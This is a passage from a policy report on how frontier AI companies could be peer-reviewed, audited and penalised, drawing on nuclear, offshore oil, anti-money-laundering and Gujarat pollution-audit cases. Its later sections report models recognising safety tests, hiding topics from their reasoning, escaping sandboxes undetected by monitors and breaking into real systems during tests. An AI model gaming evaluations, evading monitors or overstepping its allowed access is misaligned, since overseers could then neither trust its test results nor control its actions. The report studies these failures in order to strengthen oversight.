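INPO's share of the credit is uncertain. The commission on Three Mile Island called for strict government standards as well as self-policing, so companies faced both pressures at once. They also had money at stake, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive quoted in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). And because every American operator joined, researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could in the chemical industry.

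Plants in other countries improved too. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), a talk by the managing director of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, showed better performance worldwide between 1990 and 2010, although reviews outside America were often less frequent. The comparison is imperfect because those plants also had some peer review. Camacho mentions 1998 modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to INPO's work. But a plant can run smoothly for years and still be badly prepared for a rare disaster.

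The best evidence that peer review improves the worst performers is that no plant has received a 5, INPO's lowest grade, for two decades. But INPO assigns the grades itself, and its members fund it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has faulted INPO and the NRC for inspecting some plants with too little rigour, and has asked whether industry funding compromises INPO's impartiality.

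Peer review can also weaken the regulator it depends on. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh has justified plans for fewer government inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. With fewer inspections, the NRC would be less likely to notice if INPO's standards slipped.

Newcomers are a further test of peer review. Only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, which had not joined, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that newcomers have not seen the benefits and tend to regard INPO as more red tape. The established members could all suffer from an accident at a company they have no power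 to inspect.

### The world association before Fukushima

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), founded in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster, had the same basic method as INPO but less power over its members. Every commercial operator in the world belonged. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and that August Felgate described the association's weaknesses with unusual frankness:

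- WANO aimed to review every plant once in six years, but 21 stations had missed that target, some by going 10 to 13 years between reviews.
- About 30 reactors reported no incidents at all, although each was supposed to report at least one a year.
- Existing lessons from earlier incidents bore directly on 62% of the most important events of 2010.
- The gap between the best and worst quarters of the industry had not closed.

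The last point matters most for weakest-link compliance. Average performance had improved for years without the laggards catching up.

World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reported that WANO maintained the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted gaps in its work on emergency preparedness, severe accidents, fuel storage and plant design. The defence is partly fair, because reviewers mostly looked at how people ran a plant, and even a review done on time might not have questioned the height of a sea wall. But that means WANO had left out some of the most important risks. Its chairman, Laurent Stricker, said the industry had been overconfident and that WANO had not applied past lessons to reactor design, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011).

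Six days after the tsunami, WANO asked every member to check its defences against extreme events. Members reported 218 cases in which equipment that a plant would need in an earthquake was not built to withstand one, and 79 in which emergency equipment was missing or did not work. These weaknesses had persisted through years of reviews, but members reported them within about two months of being asked directly.

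The members approved reforms unanimously that October. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011) reports that reviews would take place every four years, with follow-up visits in between, and that members that did not comply would face sanctions. WANO also began to review members' head offices, where Peach Bottom's troubles had originated, and expected to have reviewed all of them by 2018 (WANO, 2015).

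### An oil industry institute without independence

The Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers in April 2010 and caused the largest oil spill in American waters. The oil spill commission wanted an industry safety institute like INPO, but adapted to the oil industry. Oil companies compete more directly than power companies, use more varied equipment and work at changing locations. They feared that inspectors from rival companies would learn their secrets, and wanted assurance that joint safety work would not lead to antitrust claims.

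The commission proposed that the institute's staff audit companies with experts on loan from the industry, under rules that protected company secrets. Companies might have to report their scores to their boards and insurers. The government, which owns the offshore oil, could require membership as a condition of drilling. The commission was firmest about independence, and thought the American Petroleum Institute (API) unfit to run the new body because the API lobbied for the industry and had opposed stronger safety rules.

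The API rejected the idea that one company's accident reflected on the whole industry. Its upstream director, Erik Milito, accused the commission of "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident" (Van Ryan, 2011, *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*). Nuclear companies had concluded the opposite after Three Mile Island and founded INPO for that reason.

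The API and other industry groups then set up the Center for Offshore Safety. In 2016 the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine called for an independent safety organisation with no advocacy role (Oil & Gas Journal, *Report calls for independent offshore oil and gas safety organization*, 2016). The academies suggested separating the Center from the API and requiring every organisation in the offshore industry to join it (WorkBoat, *Offshore safety culture reform must go further*). The Center's director replied that it had already carried out several of the recommendations and shared its work with non-members. "We'd love for everybody to be a member," the director added (Oil & Gas Journal, *Center's director responds to NAS report on improving offshore safety*, 2016).

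By 2022 the Center represented about 75% of the offshore industry by hours worked, according to World Oil (2022). It also accredits the firms that carry out safety audits required by the federal offshore regulator, so part of its work has legal force. But companies responsible for about a quarter of the work remained outside, and one of them could cause the next blowout. The Center's history shows how an industry can adopt the idea of INPO without the independence and universal membership that gave INPO its influence, though it does not prove that an independent institute would have prevented more accidents.

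### When governments grade one another in public

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to combat money laundering, relies on publicity, whereas INPO keeps its reviews confidential. Officials from several governments visit a country, grade its laws and judge how well they work in practice. The members debate the report before publishing it. Three times a year, the task force updates two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to correct serious weaknesses under increased monitoring, while the "black list" is for the most dangerous cases.

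Listing seems to change conduct. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that listed countries were quicker to make financing terrorism a crime, largely because banks treated the list as a warning. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6% of its national income on average. Countries on the list often have other problems that deter investors, so the true effect could be smaller. Pakistan spent more than four years on the grey list and had to complete 34 actions before it came off in October 2022.

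Laws have improved more than practice. The task force reported in 2022 that countries had satisfactory laws and rules on 76% of its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still did poorly at making them work. A similar gap exists between AI companies' written safety frameworks and their practice.

| Body | Who takes part | Who sees the results | What backs the review |
|---|---|---|---|
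| INPO | Every American nuclear operator | Chief executives, the insurer and, for serious problems, the regulator | Insurance premiums, suspension, a regulator that can close plants |
| WANO before 2011 | Every commercial operator in the world | Mainly the members | Peer pressure; national regulators vary |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Volunteers, with about 75% of hours worked in 2022 | Mainly the companies and the regulator | Federal audit rules, but no duty to join |
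| Financial Action Task Force | Governments | Everybody | Public lists that banks act on |

### Would the same conditions hold for AI companies?

INPO attributes its success to the personal involvement of chief executives, a focus on safety, broad support from the industry, accountability, independence and confidentiality. Comparison with the other bodies suggests that its success also depended on conditions it could take for granted, and frontier AI companies meet only some of them.

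An accident at one AI company can hurt the others, but only to a limited extent. A disaster at one laboratory could lead governments to restrict them all. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says that damage to the industry's reputation from "an AI Three Mile Island" is one of the dangers each company has too little reason to prevent. But companies can also gain from a rival's trouble. OpenAI said that its pause in 2026 had hurt its competitive position, which may have helped the other companies. Unlike American nuclear reactor operators, AI companies are not required by law to pay for one another's accidents.

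The most serious difference between nuclear power and AI is competition for customers. Most American power companies had their own territories when they founded INPO. Some have since begun to compete and still share safety information, so peer review can survive competition. But a nuclear operator learns little from a rival's maintenance records that would help it win customers. An inspector at an AI company might see an unreleased model's test results or the method that produced them, and if the inspection team were staffed like INPO's, a third of its members would return to jobs at rival companies afterward. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, companies usually take more risk when they have such knowledge of their rivals' capabilities.

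Review by direct competitors is harder to avoid in AI because there are so few companies. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry for short assignments in 2025, and could choose them from companies on the other side of the country. Among the six signatories of the White House accord, nearly every peer would come from a direct competitor. Money is a smaller obstacle, since INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, a small fraction of OpenAI's revenue.

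AI companies all store model weights, control staff access, test models before release and respond to incidents, so an expert from one company could judge another's work in these areas. But their products change much faster than reactors. OpenAI released two versions of Astra within three months in 2026, and an inspection every two years would miss most of its models. INPO's continuous monitoring suits AI better than its periodic visits do. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* describes how a company can use INPO's platform to compare its plants with the whole industry's.

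AI companies can talk frankly in private, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already share some information confidentially. But confidentiality is a bigger drawback for AI than it was for reactors. The NRC had its own inspectors at Peach Bottom, so the public did not depend on INPO alone. If AI companies graded one another secretly and no regulator saw the grades, outsiders would have only the companies' word that a laggard was improving.

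INPO could rely on an insurer that adjusted its premiums and a regulator, the NRC, that could stop a reactor to back up its peer reviews. Under the White House accord, a company that ignored its peers' criticism could keep selling its models. The European Union's AI Office has part of the NRC's role for models sold in Europe.

Rivalry between governments would complicate peer review of Chinese AI developers, but it has not prevented peer review in the nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an American industry body, runs the World Association of Nuclear Operators' Atlanta centre, whose members include two Chinese power companies. However, INPO reports that American export controls have recently restricted what it can share abroad, and controls on AI could limit such exchanges even more.

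### How could an AI review body protect secrets?

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. They argue that voluntary initiatives can reduce risk by using companies' expertise without overburdening them. They also make recommendations to national regulators, which fits INPO's experience.

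Trout proposes a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the leading developers, to cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the idea, though the company did not fund the research. The insurer could collect sensitive information and show members only a premium or a grade. Trout does not expect such an insurer to arise without a government mandate, and he would bar a company from meeting the mandate with an insurer that covers only that company.

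A simple calculation shows how a mutual could help and how it could fail. Suppose one of six companies is careless, which adds a 1% chance a year of an accident costing $12 billion. The expected cost is $120 million a year. If the six share every loss equally, each pays an expected $20 million a year, so the other five would together save $100 million a year by making the careless company improve. Without the mutual, they might have lost nothing and ignored the problem.

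But the careless company now pays only $20 million a year for its own risk, instead of the $120 million it would pay under full liability. The mutual makes the industry safer only if its inspections and prices outweigh this moral hazard. Charging the careless company a higher premium, as the nuclear insurer does with poorly graded plants, would restore some of its incentive to be careful. Setting that premium fairly is harder for AI because insurers have no long record of AI catastrophes.

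Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a body that the industry would fund and the government would supervise, modeled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Companies would submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. If the body's own staff did the testing, rivals would not need to look inside each other's models. A 30-day window would also suit the pace of releases much better than INPO's cycle.

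If such a body used permanent inspectors instead of engineers from other companies, it would lose some of the benefit of peer review, because visiting engineers take home good practices as well as secrets. It could still hold an annual meeting like INPO's. The inspectors could grade each company on how it guards its weights, handles incidents and acts on failed tests, then show all the grades to the chief executives and the government. The executives would learn which company was lagging without learning how its models work.

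## Who checks an AI company, and would the check find a lapse?

An outside checker can expose a lapse at an AI company only if they can see the evidence, recognise what it means and are free to report it. If each of these is 80% likely, the checker finds and reports the lapse only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). In 2026 at least one leading company let outsiders see much more than before, but the companies still choose most of their checkers and can withhold part of what those checkers learn.

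### What does a checker need to see?

Anyone with an account can test a model once it is on sale, but much of what companies pledge to do happens before release or in parts of the business that customers never deal with.

| To judge whether a company… | A checker needs… |
|---|---|
| controls dangerous models before release | Unreleased models, with their safeguards on and off |
| controls its own use of AI | Logs of what AI agents do inside the company, and of the alarms they set off |
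| protects its model weights | Lists of who can reach the weights, and the results of practice break-ins |
| reports its tests fairly | The raw results of every test, including any that the company left out |
| follows its safety framework | Records of who approved a release, on what evidence and over whose objections |

Internal use matters because staff often work with a model before the public can. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of the danger that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) concluded that examining a whole company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to assess this danger than the usual assessment of a single model on its release. If models are assessed only on release, a company can use a powerful model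 internally for months without any check on it.

Raw results matter because summaries can contain mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that the company's models could automate research, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because other evidence supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

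A company may also be unaware of its own lapses. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and in July disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a batch of transcripts. Staff found the batch in August while assembling records for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside examination was enough to reveal the fourth case, without METR having to find it.

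### The checkers at work in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, so it does not depend on fees from AI companies. It has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, but acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that for its first two years it had shared results mainly with government and the companies. It now publishes more, but does not always name the company. AISI described how one model behaved in its December 2026 tests, but identified it only by the code name DERWENT and did not disclose who made it, as 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out.

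METR, a non-profit, now has deeper access to one company, Anthropic. The company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain sensitive details. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

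| Checker | Access | Independence | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models before release, in some tests with safeguards off | Government body; companies supply the models | Publishes findings, sometimes without the company's name |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 | The internal version of the report | Non-profit, working on the company's terms | Anthropic could veto or redact |
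| METR's team inside Anthropic | Internal tools, much as an employee has | Non-profit, working on the company's terms | No veto over conclusions; Anthropic can redact details |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Not settled | The company hires them | No duty to publish |

None of these checkers has a legal right to a company's documents or models, unlike the European Union's AI Office.

A month before the new arrangement began, SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR would not be one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

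The point about authority is right, and it applies to any evaluator that a company lets in by choice. METR's finances partly answer the rest. It took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment that autumn, though it accepted free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can risk displeasing a company. Its published reviews have also been critical. But the autumn assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, and it covered one question at one company.

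Every checker with deep access gives thieves one more place where they could steal secrets. METR had two security incidents earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several companies' secrets would need to guard them as well as the most careful of those companies does.

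### What is unsettled about the accord's auditors?

Each of the six companies that signed the White House accord is due to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "hire" suggests that each company will choose and pay its own auditor.

Nobody has announced who qualifies to do the checking. The accord allows an "auditor or evaluator", which could mean an accounting firm that checks whether procedures exist or a laboratory that attacks the model. Anthropic has published its own criteria, which call for evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models, own no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. The other five companies are free to apply looser criteria.

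The auditor's job is also vague. In the September text, the auditor assesses a company's controls, while the December statement refers to monitoring model safety. The controls it describes are meant to stop models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways". An auditor who took that wording literally could monitor the models closely without checking how well the company protects its weights from theft.

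The only report the accord requires is to a committee of the company's own board. As Stan notes, the accord also sets no date for finishing the audit. A company could therefore sign a contract on December 31, receive a report of serious failures two years later and still have met its deadline.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's dealings with METR show what an outside review can achieve when a company cooperates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers unreleased models, monitoring of internal use and security of model weights. It argues that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend).

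Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The terms predated the new access, so Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage. It cut nothing, and its comments didn't change any conclusions.

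Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, which is worrying because the models keep getting more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

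A "low risk" rating offers little reassurance if the assessment method would also pass most dangerous models. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the assessment, and the method rates 95% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones "low risk". A "low risk" rating then reduces the chance of danger only to about 16%. If the method passed just 10% of dangerous models, the same rating would reduce it to below 3%. An auditor should therefore report how often the company's tests would catch a dangerous model, as well as whether this model passed.

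Material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also affected the verdict. Some of the withheld examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An evaluator with access to a company's internal data may still be unable to publish much of its evidence. Between August and October 2026, METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but called this estimate highly uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing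 confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a legitimate reason, because knowledge of a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. But the cuts also suit the company commercially, and they can change what readers believe. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private one gave a central estimate just below two and added that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

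A checker who reads both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can at least say whether the redactions matter. In March, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions against four criteria. For the autumn work, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The accord's published terms don't give auditors that right.

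### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

Large factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have to commission yearly pollution audits. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, who then reported to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 factories and, for two years, put a randomly chosen half of them under new rules:

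1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover an honest audit.
3. Independent staff went back to some factories and repeated a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the readings they reported were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

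The factories' emissions then fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with those of factories under the old rules, a modest average effect. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest threat of penalties from the regulator. The experiment is unusually relevant to the weakest-link problem because most programmes in other industries did little to improve their worst performers.

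A short calculation shows why an auditor's terms matter so much. Let V be what a client is worth to the auditor in future fees, and q the extra chance of losing that client after a critical report. Let d be the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and R what the auditor then loses. Honesty pays when

d × R > q × V

Suppose that an AI company's account is worth $10 million to an auditor, and a critical report raises the chance of losing it by 50 percentage points. Honesty would cost the auditor an expected $5 million. If a false report has a 10% chance of exposure, the auditor has a financial reason to be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $50 million. Raising the chance of exposure to 50% reduces that figure to $10 million. If the company cannot replace the auditor, a critical report does not put the account at risk, so even a small chance of exposure gives the auditor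 a financial reason to be honest.

The accord leaves q high and d low because the company chooses the auditor and nobody has arranged to repeat the auditor's work. Under the Gujarat approach, the companies would pay into a common fund and an outside body would assign auditors for fixed terms. A second team, perhaps from a government institute, would repeat a sample of each auditor's tests. Assignment could not be purely random, because few organisations can test frontier models and an expert on biological weapons may know little about network security. The outside body could draw from a list of approved specialists in each field.

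Working without a fee, as METR did, removes only part of the pressure on an evaluator. If its work depends on access, it still loses something when a company withdraws that access, so V includes the value of access even without a fee.

Gujarat's auditors also compared measurements with a numerical limit and reported to a regulator with the power to punish, while the accord has neither such a limit nor such a regulator. Without a limit to apply, an honest AI auditor could do what the chemical industry's certifiers did and find management systems in order at companies whose emissions did not improve. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show whether random assignment alone would have achieved as much.

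### Can an audit test a model that recognises tests?

Unlike smoke from a factory chimney, an AI model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small inconsistencies in an artificial setting, such as unrealistic data, can reveal the test.

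AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This alone doesn't show that the model cheats on tests, since a model that behaves well everywhere could have the same suspicions. But AISI also found that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, as 凤凰网科技 reports.

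In the worst case, the error could be very large. For example, a model might identify 96% of test runs as tests and behave perfectly in those, but misbehave in 20% of all other runs. Testers would then see misbehaviour in 0.8% of runs, while customers would see it in 20% if the model never identified ordinary use as a test. No one has measured a gap like this in Mythos 5.2, but a test that the model recognises so often could not rule one out. In its March review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had already named test recognition as its main disagreement with Anthropic, because it could weaken the company's evidence of good behaviour.

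More realistic tests are harder to recognise, but they can do real damage. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Its cyber safeguards were off and it had internet access, so that it had the tools a human attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

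An auditor can also rely on monitoring, in which software reviews what a model does in real use and reads the reasoning it writes down. AISI found that this too is becoming less dependable:

- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. A model that can do more in its head leaves less for a monitor to read.
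- Recent models are better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.
- In a weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm. For earlier models the figure was below 15%.

The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The model also ran without its usual safeguards, and the monitor had access only to its actions, not its reasoning. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening faster than they expected.

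These findings strengthen the case for giving auditors company records as well as models. A model that recognises a test can make the result unreliable, but it has much less influence over a list of people with access to the weights or the minutes of a meeting that approved a release.

### How else do lapses come to light?

Some lapses become public because they harm someone outside the company. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face had its own evidence of the breach. AISI published the incident that occurred during its own testing. A lapse that harms no outsider, such as an ignored test result, may be recorded only in the company's files.

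Companies' own incident reports can cover such cases, but they are hard to compare. A company that reports no incidents may be very safe, or it may not be looking. The world nuclear association had the same difficulty with the 30 or so reactors that reported nothing in a year. Anthropic found its fourth break-in because it was collecting records for outsiders, and a company that had never searched its transcripts would have had no break-ins to report. An incident count therefore means little unless the company also describes how it searched. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovering them, but a company can report only the incidents it discovers.

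Employees know things that neither tests nor incident reports reveal, such as who overruled whom before a release. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, six engineers who told the regulator about sleeping operators achieved what years of peer review had not. But breaking an AI safety pledge is usually legal, and ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, as thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. California's law narrows this gap by protecting staff responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Because the act requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, ignoring a framework can count as a breach.

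Embedded evaluators could make it easier for employees to speak up. In the proposal that Gyges quotes, Dario Amodei wanted them to verify that a company keeps its commitments and to report incidents. An engineer with doubts could raise them with an evaluator on site instead of going to a regulator or a journalist. That would work only if the company could not redact the evaluator's reports.

Companies can also warn one another. All four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A quick warning would let the partner's other customers check their own tests. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share such information, but they learn only what other members choose to tell them, and a laggard has the least reason to share.

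### Should every company face the same checks?

If safety depends on the least careful company, spending as much effort on checking the most careful one seems wasteful. Skilled evaluators are scarce. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers under pressure from the pace of releases and the rising cost of computing power. Repeating METR's autumn assessment, which covered one question, at all six signatories of the accord would take about 165 person-weeks.

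Evidence from Gujarat supports targeting as well. In a later study, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the rate of government inspections at some factories, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance hardly improved. They estimated that inspections of factories the regulator suspected reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

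Targeting a suspected company helps only if the suspicion is reasonably accurate. Suppose that one of six companies has a serious lapse, and each week of checking there has a 20% chance of finding it. The evaluators have twelve weeks in all. If they spend two weeks at each company, they find the lapse 36% of the time. If they spend seven weeks at one suspect and one week at each of the others, they find it 79% of the time when they suspect the right company and 20% when they don't. Targeting therefore finds the lapse more often than equal checking if they suspect the right company more than about 27% of the time. A random guess would be right 17% of the time, so the evaluators need some evidence, but not much.

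Public evidence can mislead about which AI companies most need checking. Anthropic has disclosed more about its break-ins than a company that never searched for any could. Sending evaluators to the companies with the most reported incidents would penalise that openness and teach other companies to report less. Reputation is also unreliable, since Google scores well on paperwork but offered the model that cheated most often in Gray Swan's tests. Checking every company equally avoids these problems, produces results that readers can compare, and is easier for a reluctant company to accept because it doesn't imply an accusation.

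The stronger design gives every company the same basic check and reserves some evaluators for extra visits. Specific events should trigger those visits, such as a refusal to hand over logs, a report from an employee, or a repeat test that contradicts the auditor's findings. Concealing an incident should count against a company, but disclosing one promptly should not. The six accord companies could agree to this among themselves, but nobody currently has the power to send a second auditor to a company that doesn't want one.

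## What penalty can a laggard face, and who may impose it?

Even an honest audit changes little if the company that fails it faces no consequences. None of the six joint pledges specifies a penalty, so any penalty must come from an industry body, the insurers and customers the laggard depends on, or a government.

### How large does a penalty have to be?

A company that weighs only money will keep a safety rule if breaking it costs more, on average, than it brings in:

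p × F + q × M > G

G is the company's gain from the breach, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that somebody detects the breach and imposes the penalty. M is the value to the company of belonging to an industry body, and q is the chance that it will lose that membership because of the breach.

Suppose a company has promised two months of final safety tests but skips them and starts selling its new model two months early. If the model brings in $100 million a month more than the one it replaces, G is $200 million. The $100 million is a modest assumption for a leading developer, since it is less than 5% of OpenAI's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

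New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027, caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The company in this example would earn that back from its model in about seven hours. Even if the state were certain to catch the company and impose the maximum fine, the company would still gain a net $199 million.

The table gives the fine that would cancel the gain. The last column assumes that the company belongs to an industry body that expels every member it catches, and that membership is worth $300 million.

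| Chance of detection and penalty | Fine needed on its own | Fine needed if expulsion follows too |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | None |
| 50% | $400 million | $100 million |
| 10% | $2 billion | $1.7 billion |

The threat of losing a valuable membership can provide much of the deterrence that a fine would, but only if a breach is likely to be detected. At a 10% chance of detection, even the threat of expulsion barely deters a laggard.

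A fine that grows with a company's turnover is harder to ignore. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $25 billion, the maximum is $750 million. A 27% chance of paying that much would be enough to cancel a $200 million gain in expectation.

The condition leaves out some of the harm a company suffers when it breaks a promise, such as engineers resigning and customers losing trust. It may also understate the gain from breaking it, because a company that is first to market can keep customers long after its rivals catch up.

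### Would the companies punish one another?

In laboratory experiments, people readily punish free riders, even at their own expense. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 money units a round. Every unit a student put into a joint project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. The groups changed every round, so no two students met twice. In the last round without punishment, 59% of the students contributed nothing.

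In other rounds, students saw what each member had contributed and could then pay one unit to take three units away from any of them. In the last round with punishment, 78% of students contributed at least 15 of their 20 units. Keeping all 20 units left a student 12 units better off than contributing them, so the other three could cancel that gain by spending four units between them. About 84% of the students punished someone at least once, even though they would never meet that person again.

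Companies are less likely to act this way. The students knew exactly who had held back, and many were angry. A company that disciplines a rival uses its own money and goodwill to make the whole industry safer, so each company has a reason to leave the job to somebody else. Low contributors may also punish high ones. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found this in some places when they repeated the experiment with 16 groups of participants around the world. An AI company criticized by a careful rival could similarly retaliate, for instance with a lawsuit.

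A standing organisation with its own staff and compulsory fees removes part of this difficulty, because all members share the cost of discipline and no company has to accuse another.

### How American brokers discipline one another

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its members and disciplines them. It oversees American brokerage firms, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes how the arrangement works:

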